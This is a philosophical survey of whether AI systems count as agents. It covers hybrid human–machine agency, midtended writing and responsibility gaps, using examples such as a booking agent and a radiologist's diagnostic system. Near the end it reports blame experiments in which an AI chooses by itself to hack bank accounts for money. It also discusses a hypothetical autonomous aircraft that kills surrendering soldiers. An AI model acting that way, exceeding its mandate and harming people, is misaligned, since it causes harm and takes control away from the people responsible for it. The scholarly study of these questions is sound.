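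The bacterium has *individuality* because its own chemistry keeps producing the parts it is made of, including the membrane that separates it from the water. It has *normativity* because it would fall apart if this process stopped, so things can be good for it, like sugar, or bad for it, like a chemical that damages its membrane. *Interactional asymmetry* means that the bacterium, not the current, is the source of its movement towards the sugar and regulates this movement by its own norms. Barandiaran and Almendros explain the need for this condition with the example of a hospital patient, who is not acting when a nurse's care does them good.

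Metabolism is only one way to meet the three conditions for agency. A person is also a set of habits that sustain one another, and someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher has standards that come from that identity. But Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT meets none of the conditions.

ChatGPT doesn't produce or maintain itself, and it is hard to say which individual would be the agent. It might be the text being processed, the network that transforms the text, or the hardware, which could run other computations just as well. Nothing is good or bad for ChatGPT, because it is not at risk of falling apart, and the measure of error used in its training came from outside. It also waits for a prompt and then runs until it produces the next output. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that the additions that turn a language model into an agent partly make up for this, since the system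 can then change the conditions for its own next steps.

They accept that machines can perform tasks, which Young doubts, but conclude that a task that would be an action if a human did it is only an "operation" when a machine does it. Popa uses the same 2009 definition but reaches a different conclusion, because she counts norms supplied by designers. Barandiaran, who helped write the definition, holds that an agent must generate its own norms.

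Some of their evidence about behaviour is now dated. They wrote in 2024 that language models never realise they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them. Chai and Railton, in a version updated in July 2026, say that most modern AI agents have components for planning, memory and continual adaptation, and that newer reasoning models adjust to feedback from the world as they work. If the AI agent pays the wrong deposit, it may notice the mismatch with the invoice and correct the payment before Ines hears about it. But these improvements don't affect the condition of individuality, because booking halls more reliably doesn't make an agent any more self-producing.

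The answer therefore depends on whether acting requires a self-maintaining individual. Tom has a stake in the booking, because if he botches it and loses his job, he may struggle to pay for food. The AI agent has no comparable stake. But Tom wrote to the church instead of the school because of the date, the budget and the piano, and the same reasons explain the AI agent's email. Tom's metabolism helps explain why success matters to him, which is a different question from what he did.

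Barandiaran and Almendros would reply that if nothing matters to a system, there are only events that we can interpret as purposeful. That position is consistent, and better machines of the same kind will not refute it. Its drawback is that it counts a bacterium as acting but not a machine that haggles over the price of a hall, however well the machine learns to haggle. An artificial system that built and repaired itself, and could perish, might still qualify. Calderonio goes further and suggests that only living beings can act.

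### Pre-programmed objectives

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also use a bacterium as their model but rely more on claims about behaviour. They distinguish basic agency, which is goal-directed action that responds to its surroundings, from autonomous agency, which requires values of one's own and the ability to reflect on them. They argue that current AI systems have neither kind.

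Their case against basic agency is that AI systems work within the "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives", respond mechanically to prompts and do not learn from experience as it happens. "Pre-programmed" is misleading for systems that, as Chai and Railton point out, acquire their abilities by applying general learning methods to large amounts of data instead of following explicit rules. The claim about learning is more accurate. Developers do most of the training before release, so the model underneath the AI agent may be unchanged after fifty bookings. But the agent can keep a record of which halls answer promptly and use it next time, and researchers are developing methods that let models adapt during use. The agent may still learn less from a year of bookings than Tom does, but this is a difference of degree that engineers are trying to reduce.

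Even a fixed objective would not rule out basic agency. Formosa and colleagues say that the bacterium's goal is survival, which no bacterium chose or can revise. They credit the bacterium with agency because it keeps adjusting how it pursues that goal. The AI agent also adjusts its approach when it gives up on the school and tries the church.

Autonomous agency is a much higher standard. An autonomous agent sets and ranks its own goals, chooses among worthwhile options and can revise its values. Formosa and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a man stuck in a pit can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He has a choice but is not directing his own life. They also compare AI systems to people raised under oppressive socialisation, because during training others impose values that the systems cannot critically revise.

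The comparison counts against the claim that only humans act. A woman whose family taught her from childhood that her place is to serve her husband may lack autonomy when she cooks his dinner, but she is still acting. So is the man in the pit when he drinks his drop of water. If AI systems are like these people, they lack autonomy but still act.

Tom can ask himself whether he wants to spend his evenings working for a choir, and resign if he doesn't. An AI agent can write a thoughtful paragraph on the same question, but it is harder to show that the paragraph reflects the agent's own values or would lead the agent to revise them. Formosa and colleagues may well be right that AI agents lack the ability to reflect on and revise their own values. But they leave open that future systems could have a limited form of moral agency without consciousness.

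### Agency in degrees

These arguments tend to treat agency as something a system either has or lacks. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* instead describes it along five dimensions, and a system can score high on one and low on another. This allows a more exact comparison of Tom, a chatbot that only writes text, and the AI agent that books halls.

| Dimension | What it takes | Tom | Text-only chatbot | AI agent |
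|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain outcomes in many situations | Yes | Yes, in a minimal sense | Yes |
| Autonomy | Starting to behave without someone's prompt, and learning instead of relying on built-in knowledge | Yes | Waits for a prompt | Limited, but one instruction can cover many tasks |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else stepping in | Yes | No | Yes, mostly online |
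| Planning | Taking steps now because they will help later | Yes | Limited | Yes |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and being able to reflect on one's reasons | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |

Dung treats only goal-directedness as necessary for the other features of agency. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lacks efficacy in his sense but remains an agent. On this account, having its goals set by people counts mainly against a machine's autonomy. Dung thinks a highly autonomous system must be able to develop goals that its designer did not deliberately give it, as a cat develops new preferences. A machine that never did so would be less autonomous, but it could still plan and affect the world.

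Crook scores his video recommender on eight dimensions and finds a similarly uneven pattern. It is high on goal-directedness, low to moderate on autonomy because it acts only when a user prompts it, and very low on embodiment and reflection on its goals. Crook warns that because people recognise agents largely by their bodies and by movement that seems to start from within, they may fail to notice that a system without either is effectively pursuing a goal at their expense.

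Graded accounts do not refute the exclusive claim, however. Dung assumes from the start that artificial agency is conceivable, on the grounds that a theory that ruled it out could not explain how AI systems differ in their agency. But someone who holds the exclusive claim can describe those differences without calling them differences in agency. Dung's minimal kind of goal-directedness is also so undemanding that a chess program has it. That may be enough for some purposes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability, says that an AI agent "wants" things only in the sense that its behaviour tends to bring about particular states of affairs. But Barandiaran and Almendros would not accept that a system acts just because it is an agent in that sense.

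Intentionality is the dimension that matters most on the standard account, which explains an action by the agent's reasons. For intentionality, Dung requires that a system have beliefs it can combine flexibly and adjust to new evidence, and that it be able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. He wrote that some present or near-future systems might meet the conditions for belief, and he thinks researchers can investigate whether they do. If the AI agent turns out to have no beliefs about halls, there will be a good case that Tom booked one intentionally and the AI agent did not. But that case would be just as strong if nobody had set the AI agent's goals.

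## Whether the agent is the human and the machine together

Asking whether Ines or the AI agent booked the hall assumes that just one of them did. Some sociologists and philosophers think that in such cases the person and the machine together form a single agent. This view, called hybrid agency, is easy to confuse with Nyholm's collaborative agency, which requires two agents, one working for the other.

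Suppose Farida, a radiologist, is reading a chest X-ray when the hospital's diagnostic system circles a faint shadow behind the collarbone that she had passed over. She looks again and orders a more detailed scan, which shows a small tumour. Who found it? Farida would have missed the tumour without the system, but the circle led to the scan only because she followed it up.

### The gun and the gunman

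The sociologist Bruno Latour's *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (1999) argues for hybrid agency by comparing two American slogans about guns. Supporters of gun control say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association replies that people kill people. Latour thinks both sides go wrong by starting with a person and a gun whose natures are already fixed. In his example, someone who only wants to injure an enemy picks up a gun and now wants to kill. Latour attributes the new goal to a new agent, the person-with-a-gun, and calls the change of goal "translation".

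He says much the same about action in general. In his examples, a chimpanzee and a sharpened stick together reach the banana, and the US Air Force flies, rather than its B-52s, because flying takes airports as well as aircraft. He attributes action to "an association of actants", where an actant is anything, human or not, that plays a part.

In *Reassembling the social*, Latour (2005) counts anything that changes a state of affairs as an actor. The test is whether someone else would have acted differently without it. A speed bump is an actor in this sense because drivers slow down for it. Latour thinks there are many ways of contributing between causing everything and doing nothing, such as allowing, encouraging or blocking, so he does not mean that the bump determines what drivers do or acts in their place.

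Translation could easily happen in Farida's hospital. Suppose the new system circles spots three millimetres wide, which radiologists used to ignore. Within a year, the department is calling patients back to check on such spots, though no manager decided that it should. Nyholm's account explains little of this, because it starts with a goal that people have already set. Some tools change people's goals. A professor in a dialogue in Latour's book says that tools "always modify the goals you had in mind", which is an exaggeration, since a new stapler rarely changes anybody's plans.

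The radiologists could see more, so they wanted to check more, and the angry man wanted to kill once killing had become easy. In both cases we can say that a tool changed what people wanted, so it doesn't follow that the new goal belongs to a compound agent.

Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, also thinks that agency is shared between people and technologies and never belongs purely to either. One of his examples is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan presents the fetus as a possible patient and can leave the parents with a decision they would not otherwise have faced, so the machine helps to create the decision as well as inform it.

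Karen Barad, a philosopher who trained as a physicist, goes further and holds that relations come before the things they relate. On Barad's view, the radiologist and the finding both take shape through the practice of scanning, marking and reading, and neither exists before it. Agency is a feature of that practice, not something that any person or thing in it has. This makes it hard to say what Farida did that the light box on her wall didn't.

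### The argument from parity

In *Material Agency*, Kirchhoff sets out the reasoning behind the claim that people and things contribute to action on equal terms. He calls this reasoning an argument by parity. Applied to Farida, it goes like this.

1. Farida and the system together carry out one activity, reading the X-ray.
2. The system plays a role in that activity that a person could play. A colleague looking over Farida's shoulder might have pointed to the same shadow.
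3. If a thing plays the same role in an activity as a person would, their contributions do not differ in principle.
4. So the system is as much an agent in the activity as the colleague would have been.

Critics reject the third step. Kirchhoff accepts that a driver, a car and the road signs can form a hybrid agent that navigates from Copenhagen to Berlin, but he denies that the signs contribute in the same way as the driver. His reason is that the human body makes its own contribution. For example, a blind man's cane helps him explore the pavement because of how he grips it and holds himself. Kirchhoff concludes that things have agency only in their relations with people, and that it differs in kind from human agency. He notes that Verbeek is also reluctant to treat people and things as fully symmetrical.

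The appeal to the body works well for canes but is less convincing for a diagnostic system, which could mark a thousand X-rays overnight with nobody in the room. A simpler objection is that whether two things play the same role depends on how finely we describe the role. The system and the colleague both pointed to a shadow, so their roles match if we describe only that. They no longer match if we add that the colleague could also remember a similar patient, worry about this one, and owe Farida an apology for a careless false alarm.

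Philosophers have also used parity to reach a different conclusion. *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) recounts Andy Clark and David Chalmers's example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the address of a museum in his notebook, and Inga, who remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that if the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, then it is part of his mind. On their view, Otto is still the one who goes to the museum, with a mind that extends beyond his head. So even if parity shows that Farida's system is part of the activity, the system might be part of how she reads X-rays, rather than part of a combined agent that reads them.

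### A button on the X-ray

Suppose a patient forgets to take off his shirt, and a button shows up on the X-ray as a small round shadow. Farida can't rule out a tumour, so she orders a second X-ray. The button passes Latour's test, because without it she would have sent the patient home. But it didn't act in the sense that Farida did.

The diagnostic system also makes a difference, but it circles shadows that resemble tumours and leaves others alone, whereas the button would have left the same mark on a healthy chest as on a diseased one. Farida's contribution differs from both because she has a reason for ordering the second X-ray, and we can ask her what it is. "Makes a difference" is too weak as an account of acting because it doesn't distinguish between these three contributions.

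Latour could reply that he wants researchers to find out what took part before sorting the participants into kinds. That is good advice, because a study of false alarms that ignored buttons would be a poor one. But "actor" then means roughly what "agent" means when people call oxygen the agent that rusts iron. Someone who believes only humans act could accept every item on Latour's list and still say Farida was the only one who acted.

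### Agency as impact

Sadjad Soltanzadeh has tried to make the idea more selective. In an article announced by the Asser Institute's *New Publication on Metaphysics of Agency* (2024), he defines agency as impact. He wants a concept useful for governing technology rather than the one true definition.

He criticises the idea that agents are things with certain inner capacities, such as reasoning and judging values. He thinks that many rules on AI assume this when they require a human to oversee a machine. One problem he sees is that a person and a machine may reach a decision together in a way that nobody can trace to the capacities of either. Another is that working with machines can erode the human's capacities, because people come to rely too much on automated advice and lose skills they no longer practise. He also points out that a person who can reason can also get tired, frightened or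 bored. If a hospital put Farida in charge of the system, she would bring these weaknesses to the job along with her good judgement.

That last point is a serious warning to anyone who writes rules about oversight. It is weaker as an objection to defining agency by capacities, since a tired radiologist still has the capacity to judge an X-ray, even if she uses it badly. Soltanzadeh himself thinks capacities are a suitable basis for human rights, because slaves have them as much as feudal lords do.

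In his own account, an agent is whatever has an impact on the people who attribute agency. An asteroid that hits a planet outside our galaxy is not an agent, because it plays no part in anyone's life here. Nor is an alien hermit who spends all day thinking, however clever. Dice are agents when somebody uses them to decide what to wear.

Soltanzadeh rejects the view that *only* the combination acts, because courts need to hold individuals liable and because it is hard to say where a combination ends. Farida and the system are part of a radiology department, which is part of a hospital, which is part of a health service. If agency belonged only to the whole, we would have to deny it to each smaller group as soon as we noticed a larger one. He therefore allows agency at every level. The system is an agent because it affects Farida's judgement, the two of them are an agent because their report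 affects the surgeon, and the hospital is an agent too.

A defender of hybrid agency could accept smaller combinations inside larger ones and still deny agency to their individual members. But they would then struggle to explain why Farida stops being an agent whenever she switches the system on.

Soltanzadeh distinguishes six "channels" through which something can have an impact.

| Channel | Example from Farida's hospital |
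|---|---|
| Goal setting | A doctor wants to know why a patient is coughing |
| Sensation | The X-ray machine and its operator produce an image |
| Evaluation | The system circles a shadow, and Farida judges what it is |
| Action | A surgeon removes the tumour |
| Design | Engineers decide how faint a shadow the system should mark |
| Regulation | The law requires a doctor to sign the report |

More impact means a higher degree of agency. Soltanzadeh thinks AI can make evaluation matter more than setting the goal, although people usually assume that whoever sets the goal has the most agency.

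On Monday, for example, Farida studies each X-ray before she looks at the circles. The system has marked an old scar, but she remembers the patient's operation and ignores the mark. Late on Friday she is forty X-rays behind and signs whatever the system suggests. On Soltanzadeh's account, the system is not an agent in Monday's diagnosis because it has no influence on the result, but on Friday it has a higher degree of agency than Farida.

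On Nyholm's account, the answer is the same for both days, since each time the system works towards a goal that people set, supervised by someone who can overrule it. But Farida's ability to overrule the system is only weak evidence that she is thinking about its suggestions. Agency as impact captures this difference between the two days, which is the best reason to take it seriously.

It is odd, though, to make agency depend on whether anyone takes notice. Suppose Farida spots a tumour by herself, but the surgeon never reads her report. Soltanzadeh would have to say that she was less of an agent than if the surgeon had read the report, just as he says that a technician is less of an agent when her company ignores her ideas. But Farida still found the tumour, so it seems more natural to say that she had less influence.

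He also gives no way to compare impacts. On Friday the system determined the content of the reports, but they would have had no effect without Farida's signature. Which of the two had more impact depends on whether we are asking why the reports had that content or why the hospital acted on them.

### Answering to others

Timaite and Castelle also reject the idea that agency is something an individual has, but they think Latour's alternative leaves out power and accountability. Following the sociologist Monica Casper, they warn that attributing agency to things can deflect attention from the people responsible for them. They see the same danger in talk of AI agents, because it could help companies shift blame onto their products.

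Timaite and Castelle borrow a two-part account of agency from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. One part is flexibility, which means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. The other is accountability, which means that other people evaluate what an agent does and treat the agent as having a right or a duty to do it. Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research. All six included some flexibility, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any part of accountability.

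Farida now looks very different from her system, because the hospital can ask her to justify a report, and she has a right to sign it and a duty to look at the X-ray first. People may complain about the system, but they don't treat it as having duties. Timaite and Castelle test whether people treat an AI agent as having obligations by asking whether anyone would give it a gift and expect one in return. They compare agency to a licence, which society can grant for a limited purpose and take away, as California has done with self-driving cars.

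This explains why Farida's judgement has a different standing from the system's circle even when both affect the diagnosis equally, which neither Latour nor Soltanzadeh can explain. But tying agency this closely to accountability seems a mistake. A castaway on an empty island answers to nobody, yet he acts when he catches a fish. Timaite and Castelle could say that he would have to answer for himself if a ship arrived. That is true, but it relies on what he is able to do, which is the kind of individual capacity they wanted to avoid. Their account also prevents us from asking whether a machine might act without being answerable, as a small child does.

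### An intention with someone else's words in it

Hybrid agency is most persuasive where the machine contributes before the person has finished deciding what to do or say. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents, but they think people and models can together produce "midtended" agency, a term that combines "intended" and "extended". Their main example is writing with software that suggests the next words. A writer produces text and checks whether it says what she meant. People used to do both themselves, but a language model can now take part in either.

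Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo illustrate the idea with a conversation. Someone complaining about the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing can't find the right word for it. A colleague suggests "abstruse," and the speaker gratefully accepts. The opinion was already the speaker's, although the colleague supplied the word.

They define midtension in terms of a person, a system that generates material, and a product such as a text. Midtension occurs when the system's contributions become part of the process by which the person intentionally creates the product, and the person keeps some sense of being its author. The person must adopt what the system offers, so it is not enough for the system to produce text while the person happens to be writing.

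Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare a language model to clay that begins to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands. Otto's notebook doesn't anticipate anything, because it only keeps what he put there. How well the model anticipates the writer depends partly on how much it can draw on, which they call the *width* of the process. This may be only the last word typed or everything the writer has ever read and written.

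*Depth* is how finely the two contributions interweave. Exchanging whole paragraphs or finished drafts counts as conversation, as when Dora wrote one section of her library report and the AI system wrote another. Midtension happens at the level of words and letters. Bodily prostheses are deeper than midtension, and devices connected to the brain are deeper still. By this measure, an AI agent that works alone for hours and returns a finished report is less closely integrated with its user than a good autocomplete, even though the agent can do much more.

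Suppose Farida types, "There is a small shadow in the left upper", and the software suggests "lobe". She accepts, which changes little. Then it suggests "unchanged since March, no follow-up needed". She accepts that too because it sounds like her, although she hasn't looked at the X-ray from March. Nyholm's account doesn't fit this case well. Farida didn't hand over a task and then supervise it, because the software's suggestion became part of what she was saying as she said it.

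Davidson's theory requires Farida's reasons to explain what she writes, but she doesn't have to choose the words in advance. People often begin a sentence without knowing how it will end, and still say it intentionally. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo therefore overstate the difficulty when they think the theory leaves little room for such cases because it requires a belief and a desire to be in place before the action.

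The sense of authorship in their definition is the harder problem. They acknowledge that people may adopt a suggestion out of trust, laziness or a fear that their own work is worse. Farida might feel she authored both suggestions, but Anscombe's question "Why?" distinguishes them. If a colleague asks why she wrote "lobe", she can point to the shadow. If he asks why no follow-up is needed, she has no reason of her own and can only say that the software suggested it and she let it stand.

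Even then, Farida is the one who made the report. Under the definition of midtension, only the person is an agent. Broncano (2025) similarly concludes that generative AI systems are tools within a structure of hybrid agency. Midtended agency is therefore compatible with the claim that only humans act, but it conflicts with the assumption, often made alongside that claim, that what people do intentionally must have begun with them.

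## Who answers for what the machine does

If the shadow that Farida's report dismissed turns out to be a tumour, she is at least partly to blame, because she let the software's words stand without checking them. Blame is harder to place when everyone was careful and the machine did something none of them expected. Some philosophers think such cases will leave responsibility gaps, where nobody can fairly be held responsible for serious harm.

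### A weapon that chooses its targets

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft identifies them correctly and kills them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial when the aircraft does it.

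1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. Neither the programmers nor the commanding officer can justly answer for the deaths an autonomous weapon causes, because they did not control its choice of targets.
3. The weapon cannot answer for them either, because we cannot punish what cannot suffer.
4. So it is wrong to fight with such weapons.

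Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect. He thinks the least we owe an enemy is that somebody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that if nobody does, we treat them like vermin.

Nyholm replies that people can answer for dangerous equipment even if they cannot predict what it will do. This weakens Sparrow's argument less than it first seems to, because Sparrow agrees. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if it does. Sparrow would say the same of an autonomous weapon if "autonomous" only meant "unpredictable". But he thinks that when an agent acts autonomously, pursuing ends of its own, nobody else can be responsible for what it does.

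That principle is too strong. As Blomberg argues, a person can be fully to blame for someone else's free action. If a shopkeeper sells a rifle to a man who has just announced that he will shoot his brother, the shopkeeper is partly to blame for the shooting, however freely the man acts. An officer who sends the aircraft knowing that it sometimes kills prisoners is in a similar position. If she could not have known, her ignorance may excuse her, as it would if a shell had a hidden defect.

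Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. He thinks nobody is responsible when child soldiers kill civilians, because the children are too young to answer for killing and their commanders do not control their choices. This seems wrong. A commander who arms ten-year-olds and sends them into a town is responsible for the people they shoot, and choosing soldiers who don't understand what they are doing makes it worse.

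Others have challenged different premises. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility for autonomous weapons. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the premise that we cannot punish a machine. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees to answer for whatever the machines do. Holding that person responsible would be less unfair because they agreed freely. But a general does nothing that deserves punishment merely by signing such an agreement.

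### Wanting someone to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher distinguishes answering for a harm from deserving punishment for it. When a drunk driver injures a pedestrian, the same person caused the injury, is to blame for it, and must pay compensation and go to prison. Danaher thinks that when a robot is involved, these may not all apply to the same person. Compensation is the easier problem. The law can make a company pay whether or not it was at fault (strict liability), or a public insurance fund can pay, but neither solution gives people someone who deserves punishment.

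1. When an agent causes a morally serious harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment, either that agent or whoever is responsible for it.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more such harms.
3. So people will look to punish robots, or those who make and program them.
4. But often neither the robots nor these people will deserve it.
5. If people want to punish someone and nobody deserves it, there is a retribution gap.
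6. So the spread of robots will produce retribution gaps.

For the first premise, Danaher cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's rules, even when doing so leaves the punishers worse off. He also cites experiments suggesting that people base punishment more on how blameworthy the offender is than on what would deter others. For the fourth, he argues that robots probably lack the mental states that blame requires. Their makers may have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it. And when a large team builds a robot, any remaining blame may be divided among so many people that no one's share comes close to matching the gravity of the harm.

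Danaher's conclusion is weaker than Sparrow's, since he does not object to autonomous robots. He also recognises that a strict believer in retribution could deny that there is a gap, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. He answers that the unsatisfied desire to punish is itself dangerous, because people may punish a scapegoat or lose trust in courts that punish nobody. He adds that the gap could help those who want the law to focus less on retribution.

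One remedy would be to treat the executives of a robotics company like military commanders, who can be held responsible for what their troops do. Danaher mentions the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Allies executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Many people find that verdict unjust, and an equally strict rule for executives could be unjust too. It might also delay self-driving cars that would save lives, and it would be hard to apply to robots built by loose networks of programmers with no one in charge.

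The size of the retribution gap depends on how often robots do harm without anyone being seriously at fault. Danaher says it will be difficult to blame makers as robots become more autonomous, but he doesn't say it will never be right. If a company skips a safety test to meet a deadline and its robot then kills someone, people at the company are to blame.

### Five cases and five questions

Nyholm thinks responsibility gaps are much rarer than this debate suggests, because the people who initiate, supervise and manage a machine answer for what it does. He supports this with five cases.

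In one example, an adult initiates a bank robbery and a child with a gun does most of the work. The adult is responsible, so whoever does most of the work is not necessarily the one who answers for it.

Nyholm then describes a driver who supervises a car on autopilot and would take over if needed, so the driver is responsible. The makers of a second car monitor how it performs and keep updating it until it drives as they think it should, and he considers them mainly responsible.

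The remaining cases involve military robots. Commanding officers set a robot's goals and will stop using it if it fails to achieve them, so they answer for what it does. If the designers also monitor whether the officers are satisfied and update the robot accordingly, officers and designers may both be responsible. Nyholm does not say which is more responsible, but he thinks we should worry about that question rather than whether anyone is responsible at all.

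The bank robbery example supports a weaker claim than he needs. The adult wanted the robbery to happen, which is most of why we blame the adult, whereas nobody wants a car to crash. A closer parallel would be a robbery in which the child shoots a customer without being told to. The adult still answers for the shooting, because anyone could foresee that a child with a gun might fire it. But the blame then depends on what the adult could foresee, and a careful carmaker may not have been able to foresee a particular crash.

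Nyholm suggests identifying the responsible people in a real case by asking who supervises the machine, who can start, stop or take over from it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands, at least in outline, how it works. He adds that people can have responsibilities because they own the machine or have a certain job, even if they don't directly control the machine.

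### Two crashes in 2016

On 14 February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California. The crash damaged the car but injured nobody. Google said, "We clearly bear some responsibility," and promised to make its software better at predicting what buses and other large vehicles would do. That May, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot collided with a truck that its sensors had not detected, killing the man in the car. Tesla expressed sympathy for the family but said the customer is "always in control and responsible". It also promised to make its sensors better at detecting moving objects in strong sunlight.

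Nyholm's questions help explain why the companies' answers differed. The person in Google's car belonged to the organisation that built and updated it, while the man in the Tesla was a customer.

| Question | Google's car | The Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises it? | Google | The customer, according to Tesla |
| Who can stop it or take over? | Google's own person in the car | The customer |
| Whose preferences does its driving follow? | Google's | Mostly Tesla's |
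| Who is best placed to observe it? | Google | The customer on that trip, Tesla over many trips |
| Who understands how it works? | Google | Tesla |

In Google's case, every answer about who is responsible leads to the same organisation. Tesla's customer could stop the car, but Tesla decided how it drove and knew more about what its sensors could miss. Nyholm thinks it makes sense to hold a driver responsible, as Tesla did, when the driver is actively supervising the car. But a driver can be able to take over without any warning that they need to.

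Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, whose work Nyholm discusses, argue that automated cars will crash so rarely that it would be unfair to expect people to stay alert enough to prevent a crash. They would make all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. A fair judgement in the Tesla case would depend on how clearly the company had told customers that the car might not detect a truck, and on whether an ordinary person could keep watching a system that usually worked. Tesla's statement doesn't resolve either question, and the company had an obvious interest in the answer.

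### People who are not on the same team

De Jong agrees with Nyholm that cars do not act on their own, but thinks that responsibility gaps remain. One person may be able to stop the car, another may be able to update it, a third may be best placed to observe it, and its driving style may follow the preferences of a fourth. The five questions then lead to four people, and Nyholm does not say how to divide the blame among them.

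De Jong's main example is Nyholm's own case of a car that serves both its owner and the company that made it. The owner and the company's programmer have different goals and no common chain of command, so if the car crashes, we cannot treat them as a team that is jointly responsible. De Jong also discusses Danaher's worry that many small shares of blame may not add up to what people think the harm deserves.

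Nyholm had already conceded much of this, since he left open how to divide responsibility in such cases. But he thought there should be no real doubt that the key people bear responsibility, and de Jong is right that Nyholm had not shown this for people who are not collaborating with one another.

But people can be to blame even when it is hard to divide the blame among them. Suppose one firm knew that its sensors failed in low sun, and the carmaker ignored its warning. Both are at fault, even if investigators never find the emails that would prove it. One person's blame also need not reduce another's. If two mechanics each notice that a car's brakes are failing and neither mentions it, each may be fully to blame for the crash.

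De Jong's worry is more convincing when several people make small, excusable mistakes that together kill someone, because then nobody deserves blame in proportion to the death. This can also happen with bridges and hospital wards, so it doesn't require the machine to be an agent, though software from many suppliers may make it more common.

### Ordinary responsibility for a tool

Köhler, who denies that the passenger and the car act together, thinks the usual rules about using instruments are enough. His best examples involve animals. Someone who trains and sells police dogs must train them well, warn buyers of the risks, and check that the handlers can control the dogs. The handler must keep the dog away from bystanders. A trainer or handler who neglects these duties is responsible if the dog bites someone. Köhler would apply similar but stricter rules to people who design and use AI systems,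 because they have more control over those systems than trainers and handlers have over dogs. He sees no moral difference between exposing a bystander to a five per cent risk of harm from a dog and to the same risk from an unreliable machine.

Suppose the self-driving car brakes too late and the cyclist breaks a leg. The company knew from its tests that the car was slow to react to swerving cyclists, but released it anyway. For Nyholm, the company is responsible because it monitors the car and decides how it brakes. For Köhler, it is responsible because it supplied an instrument it knew was dangerous. If the company had instead warned the passenger to watch for cyclists and take over, but she had read her book, she would bear at least some of the blame on both views.

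The two views could differ if nobody was careless. Suppose the company tested the car for years, the passenger followed the instructions, and the car braked late because of a fault that nobody could reasonably have found. Köhler would call this an accident for which no one is responsible and say there is no gap to fill. But the company still initiated, supervised and managed what the car did, so it is responsible if we take Nyholm's formula literally.

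That disagreement is not really about collaboration. A supervisor is not usually to blame when a careful trainee has a freak accident, even though they were working together. A legal system can also make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for any harm it does, however careful the keeper was. Köhler could accept strict liability for self-driving cars, and Nyholm could excuse a blameless company, without either changing his mind about whether the car was anyone's partner.

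The instrument view does make de Jong's case easier to approach. The owner and the company each have their own duties, as a dog's handler and its trainer do, and we can ask whether each met those duties without first showing that the two were on the same team.

### What people blame when a machine is "an agent"

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, warns that companies could escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Whether this would work depends on how people react to such language, and the experimental results are mixed.

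Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, began with a portrait that an art collective made with AI and Christie's sold for $432,500. They had people read about a similar artwork, which either won acclaim or broke copyright law. One version described the AI as an artist's tool, and the other described it as an artist. Readers of the second version gave more responsibility to the AI and less to the human artist, but they also gave more to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. Participants divided an imaginary $400,000 award or fine among the humans in much the same way. Calling the AI an agent therefore moved responsibility between people as well as from people to the machine. However, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge, the AI also did more by itself in the second version, so the wording may not explain the result.

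Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much the AI decided. In one experiment, 159 people read one of three stories in which an AI system stole money by hacking bank accounts, and rated how much the user and the AI were to blame, from 0 to 100. In another experiment, with 160 other people, the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking.

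| What happened in the story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to make money by hacking, and it did | 87 | 47 |
| The human told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the human to make money by hacking, and the human did | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told the human to make money, and the human chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

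These participants blamed the user much less once the AI chose the method, but letting it choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. They also judged humans more harshly than the AI in the same role, giving 94 points of blame to a human who chose to hack and 74 to an AI that did so.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, the user's blame was 28, compared with 50 when the story presented the AI as a single system, even though the user had done the same thing in both versions. This is worrying for anyone who has to explain a complicated product to a jury, although the comparison is between groups from separate experiments. Adding a negligent developer to the story also reduced the user's blame, but left the AI's about the same.

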